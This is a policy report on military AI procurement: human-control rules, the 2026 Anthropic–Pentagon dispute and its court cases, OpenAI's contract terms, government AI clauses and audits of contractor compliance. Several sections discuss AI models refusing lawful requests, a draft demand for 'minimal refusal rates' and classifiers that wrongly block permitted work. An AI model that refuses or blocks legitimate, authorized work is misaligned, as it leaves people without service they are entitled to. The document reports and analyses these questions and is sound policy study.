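A project that fails gets no money from the fund, but the ban is narrow. A weapon only has to allow the *possibility* of control, so one with an approval mode that operators can switch off might qualify for funding. The ban covers strikes against humans, which leaves room to argue about a drone that targets vehicles with crews inside. The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control, so the screeners have to judge it from an applicant's description of a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The ban also applies only to the fund's own money, so a member state can still develop or buy such a weapon with its national budget.

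Britain instead assigns duties to people. Its 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision, or control through limits that people set in advance. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), an internal directive that governs how its programs carry out such commitments. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams to assess an AI system's ethical risks and manage them throughout its life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

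The duties in an internal directive bind private suppliers only when program teams write them into contracts, for example by requiring evidence about training data, testing and known limits. The British approach therefore depends on each team to turn "context-appropriate" into numbers. Its advantage over the American phrase is that an auditor can ask a named officer why a project chose three seconds of review instead of ten.

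Neither model contains anything like the table above, or the checkable numbers that Goussac and Boulanin want in a specification.

### Operators who approve by reflex

Giving people the power to stop a weapon does not ensure that they will use it when they should. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, although the crews could have held fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the crews had been trained to trust its software. The current directive would generally exempt supervised defenses of this kind from the senior review.

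The objection has force because the usual measure of performance, the share of correct decisions, can be almost the same for a careful operator and one who approves everything. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 950 are correct. An operator who approves them all is right 95 percent of the time but approves 50 attacks on wrong targets. A careful operator who catches 40 of the 50 errors but also wrongly rejects 30 real targets is right 96 percent of the time and approves ten attacks on wrong targets.

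A specification can distinguish operators who examine target proposals from those who approve them without looking if it sets a minimum share of errors that trained operators must catch. Testers would plant wrong proposals in an exercise and count the rejections. If operators miss most of them, the company has to improve the display or the army has to slow the proposals, then test again. After fielding, the army can check the logs. An operator who approves 200 targets in a row, each as soon as a ten-second timer ends, is probably not examining them.

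This reply only partly succeeds. Operators in an exercise know they are being tested, and they may behave differently at four in the morning in the third month of a war. Planting false targets in live operations would be a better test, but a dangerous one, because the system would have to ensure that no weapon was ever fired when an operator approved a false target. If operators keep failing after several redesigns, the army should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and rely on tighter limits on where and when the weapon can attack.

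### Tactics that change and links that fail

Officers also object that a fixed specification will not keep up with changes in the fighting. A ten-second review that made sense against trucks on a road may be far too slow against launchers that fire and leave within a minute, and changing the contract to shorten it could take months.

The army can avoid most of this by specifying which controls must exist and letting commanders set their values. The company builds the area box, the time window and the review timer as settings. A brigade can adjust them for each mission down to a minimum level of control. Only a more senior commander can go below that level, and the software records who did so and when. The army can then adapt without changing the contract. However, the limits can loosen from one mission to the next without anyone noticing, so someone outside the brigade has to check the records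 regularly.

Lost communications are a harder problem, because an abort button does nothing when the radio link is down. If the contract requires every drone to abort when it loses its link, an enemy can stop the attack with a jammer. Commanders who lose attacks this way will soon press for software that ignores the rule.

A narrower rule lets more of the attacks go ahead. If an operator has already selected a particular vehicle when the link fails, the drone may continue toward it for at most 60 seconds but may not switch to another. If 40 of the 50 drones had a selected target within 60 seconds' flight when they lost contact, those 40 can still attack the targets a person chose. A drone that searches for a new target after losing contact is an autonomous weapon under the directive and would normally need the senior review. The only human control over it is what the commander knew and decided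 at launch, so the box and the time window have to be small.

When the other ten drones break off, the specification must state whether they fly home, land or destroy themselves, because a drone that lands intact behind enemy lines gives the enemy its software as well as its hardware. Testers then have to fly the whole sequence with the radio switched off.

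## What happened when AI companies and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms?

The military normally sets the limits on what the weapons it orders may do. In 2026 a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, insisted on keeping two limits of its own, and the Department of Defense responded by shutting it out of defense work. The dispute went to two federal courts, and the news site The Intercept sued for the underlying agreements, so the public can follow much of it through documents.

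### The July 2025 agreements

The department's AI office signed prototype OTAs with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, much of which the government blacked out. The companies agreed to build prototypes for all the armed forces, for purposes including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

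Under all four agreements, the department may give the company test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The company gives feedback on those plans and explains how its models perform and what it expects from later ones. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join officials in tabletop exercises, where they talk through a simulated situation. The companies also forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. Her objection is fair, but nobody outside a company knows an unreleased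 model as well as its developer does, so the department probably needs both the forecasts and an independent check on them.

Sharing test datasets lets a company train on the department's benchmark, which would make its score a poor measure of how the model will do on new material. The briefings also give four companies an early view of what the military will want, possibly before anyone has written a requirement.

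### The two limits Anthropic kept

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while these bans were in force, and it did not at first treat them as a security problem.

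In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 made the department's bargaining position a general rule. It required every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by July 8. This language lets the government use a system for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

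Much of what restrains a military is not law, so a contract term that allows all lawful uses may permit more than it seems to. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. The law may also not cover things that were impractical before AI. An analyst might lawfully read a thousand public posts by Americans, but software could read a billion and profile each author. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, writing that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

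Amodei's argument about weapons was different. Anthropic did not think Claude was yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In January he told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

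Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

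Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed time to replace it six months. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that wider ban.

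The department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Michael finished on March 2. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The deal failed, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) analyzes the parts the company disclosed. The agreement allows any lawful use and ties the disputed uses to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and military involvement in policing. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed.

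Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted amended terms by March 2. The new wording says that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Altman admitted that the original deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

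The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a released version of OpenAI's agreement under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a version with the same number on February 6, according to a separate page. OpenAI says the released document is an early draft, and that it rejected the wording and the department removed it. The government's lawyer first told The Intercept that the version with that wording was the signed contract, withdrew the statement within hours, and later wrote that it was not the final version. A department spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

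Outsiders can't settle the question yet, because the government has not released the final text and blacked out the equivalent passage in the February 27 version. But the draft is good evidence of what the department wanted. A refusal rate is a measurable requirement, much like a detection rate. A developer paid to reduce refusals would retrain the model to comply more often, which could remove safeguards as well as needless refusals. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had some requests needlessly refused because it was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

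The February 27 version also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, and has a "System Oversight" section that is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google or xAI. The department reached follow-up agreements with both companies for classified networks. By May, when it cleared other firms for those networks, it had several replacements for Anthropic.

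### Two courts, two answers

Two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic. A 2010 provision lets the defense secretary exclude a source from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power. Anthropic is the first American company to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

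Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also read the 2010 provision as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had refused openly. The department had broken its own rules because the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

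On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reason to fear Anthropic would alter Claude so that it could not carry out national-security tasks that the department considers necessary and authorized by contract. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

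The judges are applying different laws, but they also disagree about whether a supplier's open refusal is evidence that it might secretly alter its product. The department first argued that Anthropic could change Claude or shut it off during an operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the government has installed it. The department still worries about the next version, which Anthropic would train.

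Lin thought the department had not explained a leap in its reasoning, and she noted that it and its contractors test every new model before use. Those tests can miss rare refusals. A model that refuses one request in 10,000 would refuse at least once in only about 3 percent of 299-trial tests. But that is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The case against Anthropic therefore depends on whether the company can be trusted, and there is little evidence of bad faith. Michael's memo cites the terms the company insisted on, its statements to the press, and a question that someone at Anthropic asked about an operation. Amodei had already told the department that he had no objection to that use.

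Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the dispute, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was still open in October. For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own work, but Lin's order prevents other agencies from enforcing the president's ban and lets defense contractors use Claude outside their work for the department.

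Future suppliers will notice the size of the penalty as well as the legal result. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company that wants a usage limit in its contract therefore has to consider how insisting on it might affect the rest of its business.

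### Three ways to set a limit

Anthropic wanted explicit bans, while OpenAI accepted limits that refer to existing law and added technical safeguards it calls its "safety stack". OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, that it controls access and monitoring, and that it can run and update classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests).

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence unit wants a model to search ten million messages for foreign agents, and 300,000 of the messages are by Americans. The supplier thinks this is domestic surveillance, but the unit's lawyers think it is a lawful foreign search.

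| | Explicit ban | Reference to existing law | Technical safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who interprets it | Each side reads the words for itself, until a court or a named arbiter decides | The government's lawyers, in the first instance | The supplier, when it sets the classifier |
| When it takes effect | When the supplier learns about the search and objects | When the lawyers conclude that the law forbids the search | Before the model answers |
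| What follows a breach | A claim, withdrawal from the contract, or refusal to supply the next model | A claim after the search, if the contract allows one | The system blocks the request, or the supplier cuts off access |

The explicit ban gives the supplier the best argument but no way to stop the search. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude or enforce its policy technically, and it would probably have learned of the search from a leak or a newspaper. Michael complained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the department called them for permission in real time. A general in the middle of an operation would reasonably find that intolerable, but an explicit ban could not prevent a violation without such a requirement.

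When a supplier defines a limit by reference to law, it lets the government interpret that limit first. Tillipman shows how much depends on single words in OpenAI's amendment. If "domestic surveillance" has no definition, the unit can say that it was looking for foreigners and watched the 300,000 Americans only incidentally, not "intentionally." The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the structure favors the second reading.

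A technical safeguard, such as a classifier, can block a forbidden request before it is carried out, without a judge's ruling. However, it makes mistakes that its user cannot easily overrule. If the department sends 50,000 requests a day and ten are forbidden, a classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks one lawful request in 1,000 would block about 59 requests, of which about 50 would be lawful. Some of those lawful requests might be urgent, and officers would soon regard the safeguard as an obstacle.

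A supplier can monitor how people use a model and update its classifiers only if the supplier runs the model. If an army requires software that works offline on a laptop or a drone, as in the vehicle-recognition example, the supplier can still train refusals into the model but can't do either of these things. Suppliers can therefore monitor office chatbots far more easily than weapons at the front, where one of Anthropic's two limits would have mattered most.

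The Pentagon may not accept a company's safeguards. Tillipman reads Hegseth's order to use models free of usage constraints as covering technical safeguards too. She asks which would prevail if OpenAI's safety stack blocked a use that the "any lawful use" term permits. Altman has told employees he hopes OpenAI's models will be good enough that the government accepts the safety stack even if it "annoys them". He expects at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wants.

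### Why the type of agreement decides the remedy

A ban on certain uses of AI gives a supplier different rights depending on the type of agreement it appears in. Under a standard FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act generally requires the supplier to keep working during a dispute and file a claim afterwards. The government can also order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A supplier that wins its claim usually gets money. That is a poor remedy if a military unit searches Americans' messages in violation of the ban, because the search costs the supplier nothing and the Americans are not parties to the contract.

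An OTA falls outside that act, so each side relies on the terms it negotiated. These might include arbitration, a duty to suspend a disputed use, or a right to withdraw within 30 days. If the agreement doesn't cover these points, the supplier may have no clear procedure to follow. OpenAI did not disclose which type of agreement it signed, so outsiders cannot tell what the company could do about a breach.

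Many models also reach the military through another company. Claude ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, under a usage policy that the platform companies had accepted. In such an arrangement, the developer can enforce its terms mainly against the platform company, which has its own government contract and strong reasons not to upset a large customer.

A supplier's right to withdraw is of limited use because the supplier can use it only after the harm has occurred, and doing so removes the whole product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth likewise announced in February that Anthropic must keep serving the department for up to six months, even though he was calling the company a security risk.

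### Terms the buyer writes

The government can write a clause once and put it in thousands of contracts, while a supplier has to bargain for each limit. By early March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) had drafted an AI clause for civilian purchases. According to Tillipman, the draft would extend the "any lawful" standard to those purchases and bar systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

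The law firm Wiley explains the final clause in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, so it took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products built on language models when they handle government data. A contractor must report a serious violation within 72 hours and pass the terms down to subcontractors that develop or run the model. The clause overrides a supplier's policies or terms of service where they conflict. It might therefore void a supplier's rule on how long it keeps government data but leave a ban on some unrelated use in place.

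The Department of Defense followed with its own guidance on October 20, when John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office, told buyers how to apply a 2025 executive order that requires language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the order is mandatory but that offices can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Tenaglia supplied a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, standard language for calls for offers, and a contract clause. How much information an office can get will vary, because a company that resells a model knows less about it than the developer does.

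Both steps took time, since the executive order was 15 months old by then, but they were quick compared with legislation. The government did not need any particular supplier's consent for either, though a company that dislikes the terms can decline the business.

The available contract templates also steer developers. Contracting officers now have standard wording on neutrality and an order to write any-lawful-use terms, but the department's framework for assessing model performance is not due until June 2027. Officers in a hurry will use the existing wording, so developers will see a neutrality clause in most contracts but an error limit only in some, and will prepare their documents accordingly. Neutrality is also harder to test than a detection rate. The executive order bars developers only from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, and that qualifier helps them in the same way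 that OpenAI's amendment helps the department.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Defense officials argue that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Few people would want an aircraft maker to choose which targets its customers may bomb, and a company's executives answer to investors, not voters.

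On the practical side, Michael warned that the department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the department in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. On this view, Anthropic's mistake was trying to sell its product while keeping control of it.

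Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion, although she thinks the military's AI needs more safeguards. She told The Intercept that it is worrying when private corporations make wartime decisions that are ultimately duties of the state.

This argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. It is weaker against Anthropic's terms, which ruled out two uses in advance and left every other decision to the department. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond those terms. The Pentagon's position explains why the department might drop a supplier, but not why it should try to stop that supplier from doing business with others.

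### The companies' case

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what its product cannot do. Manufacturers often state the conditions in which equipment is safe, and a buyer who ignores a crane's load limit can't blame the manufacturer. Amodei wrote that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do". This argument supports the ban on autonomous weapons better than the ban on surveillance, where the model might work very well. It also implies that the weapons ban should end when tests show that the model is reliable, so the contract could have named the tests.

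The company based its position on surveillance partly on its values and partly on the age of the law. It told the court that giving up limits it considers essential would undermine its founding purpose. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sabotage the department.

Other companies worry about the precedent. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic bases its request for a rehearing on the danger that the government could punish US companies for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges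 for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

Competition limits what any company's refusal can achieve, because the department needs only one willing supplier. If four companies each had a 70 percent chance of refusing a particular use, and decided independently, all four would refuse only 24 percent of the time. Once one accepts, the others have less reason to hold out. Anthropic's refusal changed who supplies the department, and the public reaction to it helped push OpenAI to amend its terms, but it did not establish a rule for the whole market.

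### The case for statute

Jessica Tillipman thinks both sides are using procurement to settle questions it was not designed for. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without a public debate. In March, Altman and administration officials were explaining and revising terms on military surveillance on social media. The next contract may be different, and the public may never see it. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide on surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight.

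A statute would also bind the department whichever supplier it used, so it could not avoid restrictions by switching suppliers. It would cover models that the military downloads and runs itself, where there may be no supplier able to refuse.

Statutes have weaknesses too. The executive branch interprets them first, often in secret, and courts hesitate to intervene in wartime. When the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. A law can also be out of date before it takes effect, and Congress might choose looser limits than Anthropic did. Even so, Tillipman is right on the main point that the public should be able to read limits meant to protect it, and that those limits should not depend on which company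 won the contract.

Contract terms would still be useful if a law limited how the military could use AI. A statute could forbid mass surveillance of Americans, so that neither party could bargain the limit away. The contract could then require the supplier's system to log searches involving Americans' data and let an inspector check the logs.

### What Congress has done

Congress has not decided what a supplier may refuse. It passed the two laws that Hegseth used, but Lin interprets the 2010 provision as a response to legislators' worries about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The fiscal 2026 defense act's provisions on assessing AI models and reporting waivers regulate the department's own conduct and do not specify which usage limits it should accept in a contract.

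The human supervision rules in the Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would, by law, apply a weaker version of one of Anthropic's limits on weapons to every supplier. They would still allow a weapon to select and attack targets by itself while someone watched. The House committee's draft leaves more of the decision to the Pentagon.

Surveillance is harder to settle with a clause in a defense bill, because the existing rules are spread across the Constitution, intelligence law and executive orders. OpenAI's contract amendment cites the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Legislators who wanted to replace such contract terms would have to answer questions that OpenAI's amendment leaves open. They would first have to decide whether a search for foreigners counts as domestic surveillance when the software also produces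 information about 300,000 Americans.

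## Do suppliers and programs comply with such terms?

To determine whether suppliers and programs comply with such terms for military AI, someone would need a list of the contracts that contain a testing, security or human-control clause. For each contract, the list would show whether anyone ran the required test, on which version of the software, with what result, and what officials did after a failure. Suppose 200 contracts each required a test, testers ran 150 of the tests, 30 products failed, and officials withheld payment in three of those cases. Then a quarter of the required tests never happened, and officials withheld payment after a tenth of the failures.

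No government appears to publish such a list. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish even how states apply their responsible-AI commitments in procurement, and the agencies in GAO's review of 13 AI purchases did not systematically record what they learned. The available evidence consists of a handful of audits, a few official statements about autonomous weapons, and a much longer record on cybersecurity clauses.

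### What the Inspector General has checked

Most of the direct evidence comes from the Department of Defense's Inspector General, an internal watchdog that reports to both the secretary and Congress. It has examined AI projects several times, but has mostly looked at their security, paperwork and policy.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) covered four parts of the department and two contractors with AI projects. Neither the offices nor the companies consistently enforced strong passwords, locked idle systems, scanned for viruses or watched for unusual activity. The auditors asked contracting staff to verify that the companies had fixed the problems. They also told the department's AI center to develop a way to count its AI projects accurately, because nobody could draw a representative sample without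 one. In May 2025, almost five years later, a federal database that tracks the Inspector General's recommendations apparently still listed some from this audit to the armed services as open.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that officials followed the federal rules on monitoring. It covered four contracts and one cooperative agreement, all awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Officials met the contractors every week and inspected the algorithms after each round of testing and fielding. Their only failing was not documenting their methods, so the next team could not learn from them, but they produced written procedures before the evaluation ended.

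This good result concerns whether staff watched the work as the rules require, which they can do closely without having a demanding standard to enforce. For the four contracts, the companies supplied the statements of required results, and the contracting officer put them into the contracts. Officials at the agency that later took on Maven told GAO that they could not hold companies to their weekly deliverables.

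The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covers only strategy and policy, although its full title also mentions acquisition. In 2024 the Inspector General set out to examine how the office buys and develops AI, but dropped that part after finding that basic policy was missing. The office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later.

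The evaluators said they would consider returning to the question of buying. From late July to early September 2026, the DoD Inspector General listed no audits or announcements on AI contract terms. The closest was a new audit of whether the department is carrying out its acquisition reforms in the Navy's extra-large unmanned undersea vehicle program. In February 2026, the Inspector General finished another Maven evaluation, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, on how well the agency had integrated the system. The evaluation and its single recommendation are classified, and the recommendation was still open when the evaluation appeared in the federal database.

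Agreements outside the FAR are harder still to check, because the department has had trouble finding them in its own records. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021) examined 13 large agreements active in fiscal 2018 and 2019. The auditors did not choose them at random, so the errors may not be typical. Acquisition Talk's *DoDIG finds issues in OT reporting, consortium mgmt fees, and more* (2021) quotes what they found when they compared the federal contract database with the actual projects:

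| Service | Agreements sampled | Value in the database | Actual projects | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 7 | $22.4 billion | 503 | $8 billion |
| Navy | 3 | $1.1 billion | 72 | $95 million |
| Air Force | 3 | $1.1 billion | 143 | $627 million |

The database showed nearly three times the real value and grouped 718 projects under 13 entries. To find out which of those projects included a testing clause, an official would have had to ask the consortium managers. The department accepted nearly all of the 13 recommendations in 2021, but the DoD Inspector General still listed four as open in early 2026.

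### An unknown number of weapon reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09 took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review under the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a report from the same year in which the Congressional Research Service also said it knew of none.

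The department has since stopped answering questions about its autonomous weapon reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson twice declined to discuss any particular weapon. At a conference that August, a senior official said the review process in the updated Directive 3000.09 had started but the details were classified. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" about the process in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

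The 2019 answer of zero is hard to interpret. The department may have been building no weapons of the kind the directive covers, or program offices may have classed their weapons as semi-autonomous or found an exemption, perhaps correctly. Breaking Defense could not establish in 2023 whether any weapon had ever gone through the review. To tell compliance from evasion, an outsider would need to know how many programs considered whether the review applied and why each decided it did not. A working group has helped programs make this decision since 2023, so its records would be the place to look.

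Congress has asked for part of this information. According to DefenseScoop (2024), which described the provision before it passed, the department's yearly report to the defense committees must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, those that received a waiver and those still under review. The first report was due on December 31, 2025. The law does not require the department to publish it, and it is not clear from the public record whether the committees received it on time. Even a complete list would leave out the weapons that program offices decided were exempt.

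### Guidelines that nobody had to follow

The Responsible AI Toolkit was the department's main attempt to put its ethical principles into practice. It gives project teams a process for identifying and tracking how well an AI project matches the principles. But the DoD Inspector General noted that the AI office describes the process as voluntary, so a supplier or program that ignored it broke no rule. A program office could make parts of it binding by copying them into a contract, though there seems to be no public count of how many did.

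The AI office was drafting a department-wide instruction on AI alongside its charter, and that instruction was supposed to provide binding policy. In 2024, the office told the evaluators that it was about to issue the instruction. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) began checking unfinished AI recommendations, including those from the earlier evaluation.

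*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January 2026 strategy memo, argues that the memo redefines responsible AI, departing from the earlier framework's aim of assurance over a system's whole life. The older guidelines, which were optional, are therefore partly out of date, and the department never measured how many suppliers followed them.

### Cybersecurity, where a record exists

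Defense contracts have long required companies to protect sensitive military information on their own networks. The standard is a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covering areas such as who can log in, how the company encrypts files and what it does after a break-in. For years the Defense Department mostly relied on companies to report their own compliance. They assessed themselves and submitted a score from −203 to 110, where 110 means every control is in place.

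Outside audits have found gaps in compliance. A 2019 Inspector General report on the systems of nine contractors found deficiencies against the standard, according to PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts. A later audit of ten academic and research contractors that held military research information found that they had not applied the controls consistently either, MeriTalk reported. Both samples are too small to give a rate for the whole industry.

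The best-documented case concerns MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company. In January 2021 it reported a security score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. The company admitted these facts and agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It had also used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure that the host met the required security standard.

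The government learned of this from a whistleblower, not an inspection. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of what it recovers. His share was $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the case, one of a series on cybersecurity, the first to rest on a contractor's failure to correct its score after an outside assessment came in lower.

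A company called MORSE Corporation, apparently the same firm, also held one of the four Maven contracts. The Justice Department did not name the contracts in its case, so the violations may have had nothing to do with Maven. In 2021, while Inspector General staff were finding that officials had monitored the Maven contracts properly, MORSECORP was, by its own later admission, falling short on security in Army and Air Force work. Weekly meetings about an algorithm's performance would not have covered the company's email host.

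Self-assessment gives companies a weak incentive to be honest. Suppose full compliance would cost a firm $500,000 and getting caught without it would cost $4.6 million. Compliance then saves money only if the chance of getting caught is above about 11 percent. With few inspections, that chance depends largely on whether the firm employs a whistleblower like Berich.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began phasing into new contracts in November 2025. Most firms could still assess themselves in the first year, and the department scheduled independent assessments to begin in the second year for many companies that hold sensitive technical information. In 2024 it estimated that a three-year cycle of outside assessment would cost a small firm a little over $100,000, on top of the cost of the controls themselves. That is a minor expense for a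 large contractor, but it is about two-thirds of a $150,000 SBIR award, which may be a start-up's first defense income. Some small firms will probably decide that military work is not worth the trouble.

### What carries over to AI

AI suppliers have the same reasons to overstate their results as MORSECORP had, and the buyer finds it even harder to notice. If the maker of the vehicle-recognition software reports that it finds 90 percent of vehicles, the army should treat that number with the caution it should have applied to MORSECORP's 104. AI suppliers should also have a duty to correct their scores. A supplier whose own later tests show 70 percent should have to tell the army within a fixed number of days, and the False Claims Act could give its engineers a reason to speak up if it doesn't.

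Prosecuting a company for reporting a false accuracy figure works only if the contract defines that figure. Suppose the software finds 90 percent of vehicles on plains and 60 percent in forest, and the company reports 90. The report is false if the clause specifies forest, but if the clause asks for "high accuracy in operational conditions", a prosecutor has very little basis for a case.

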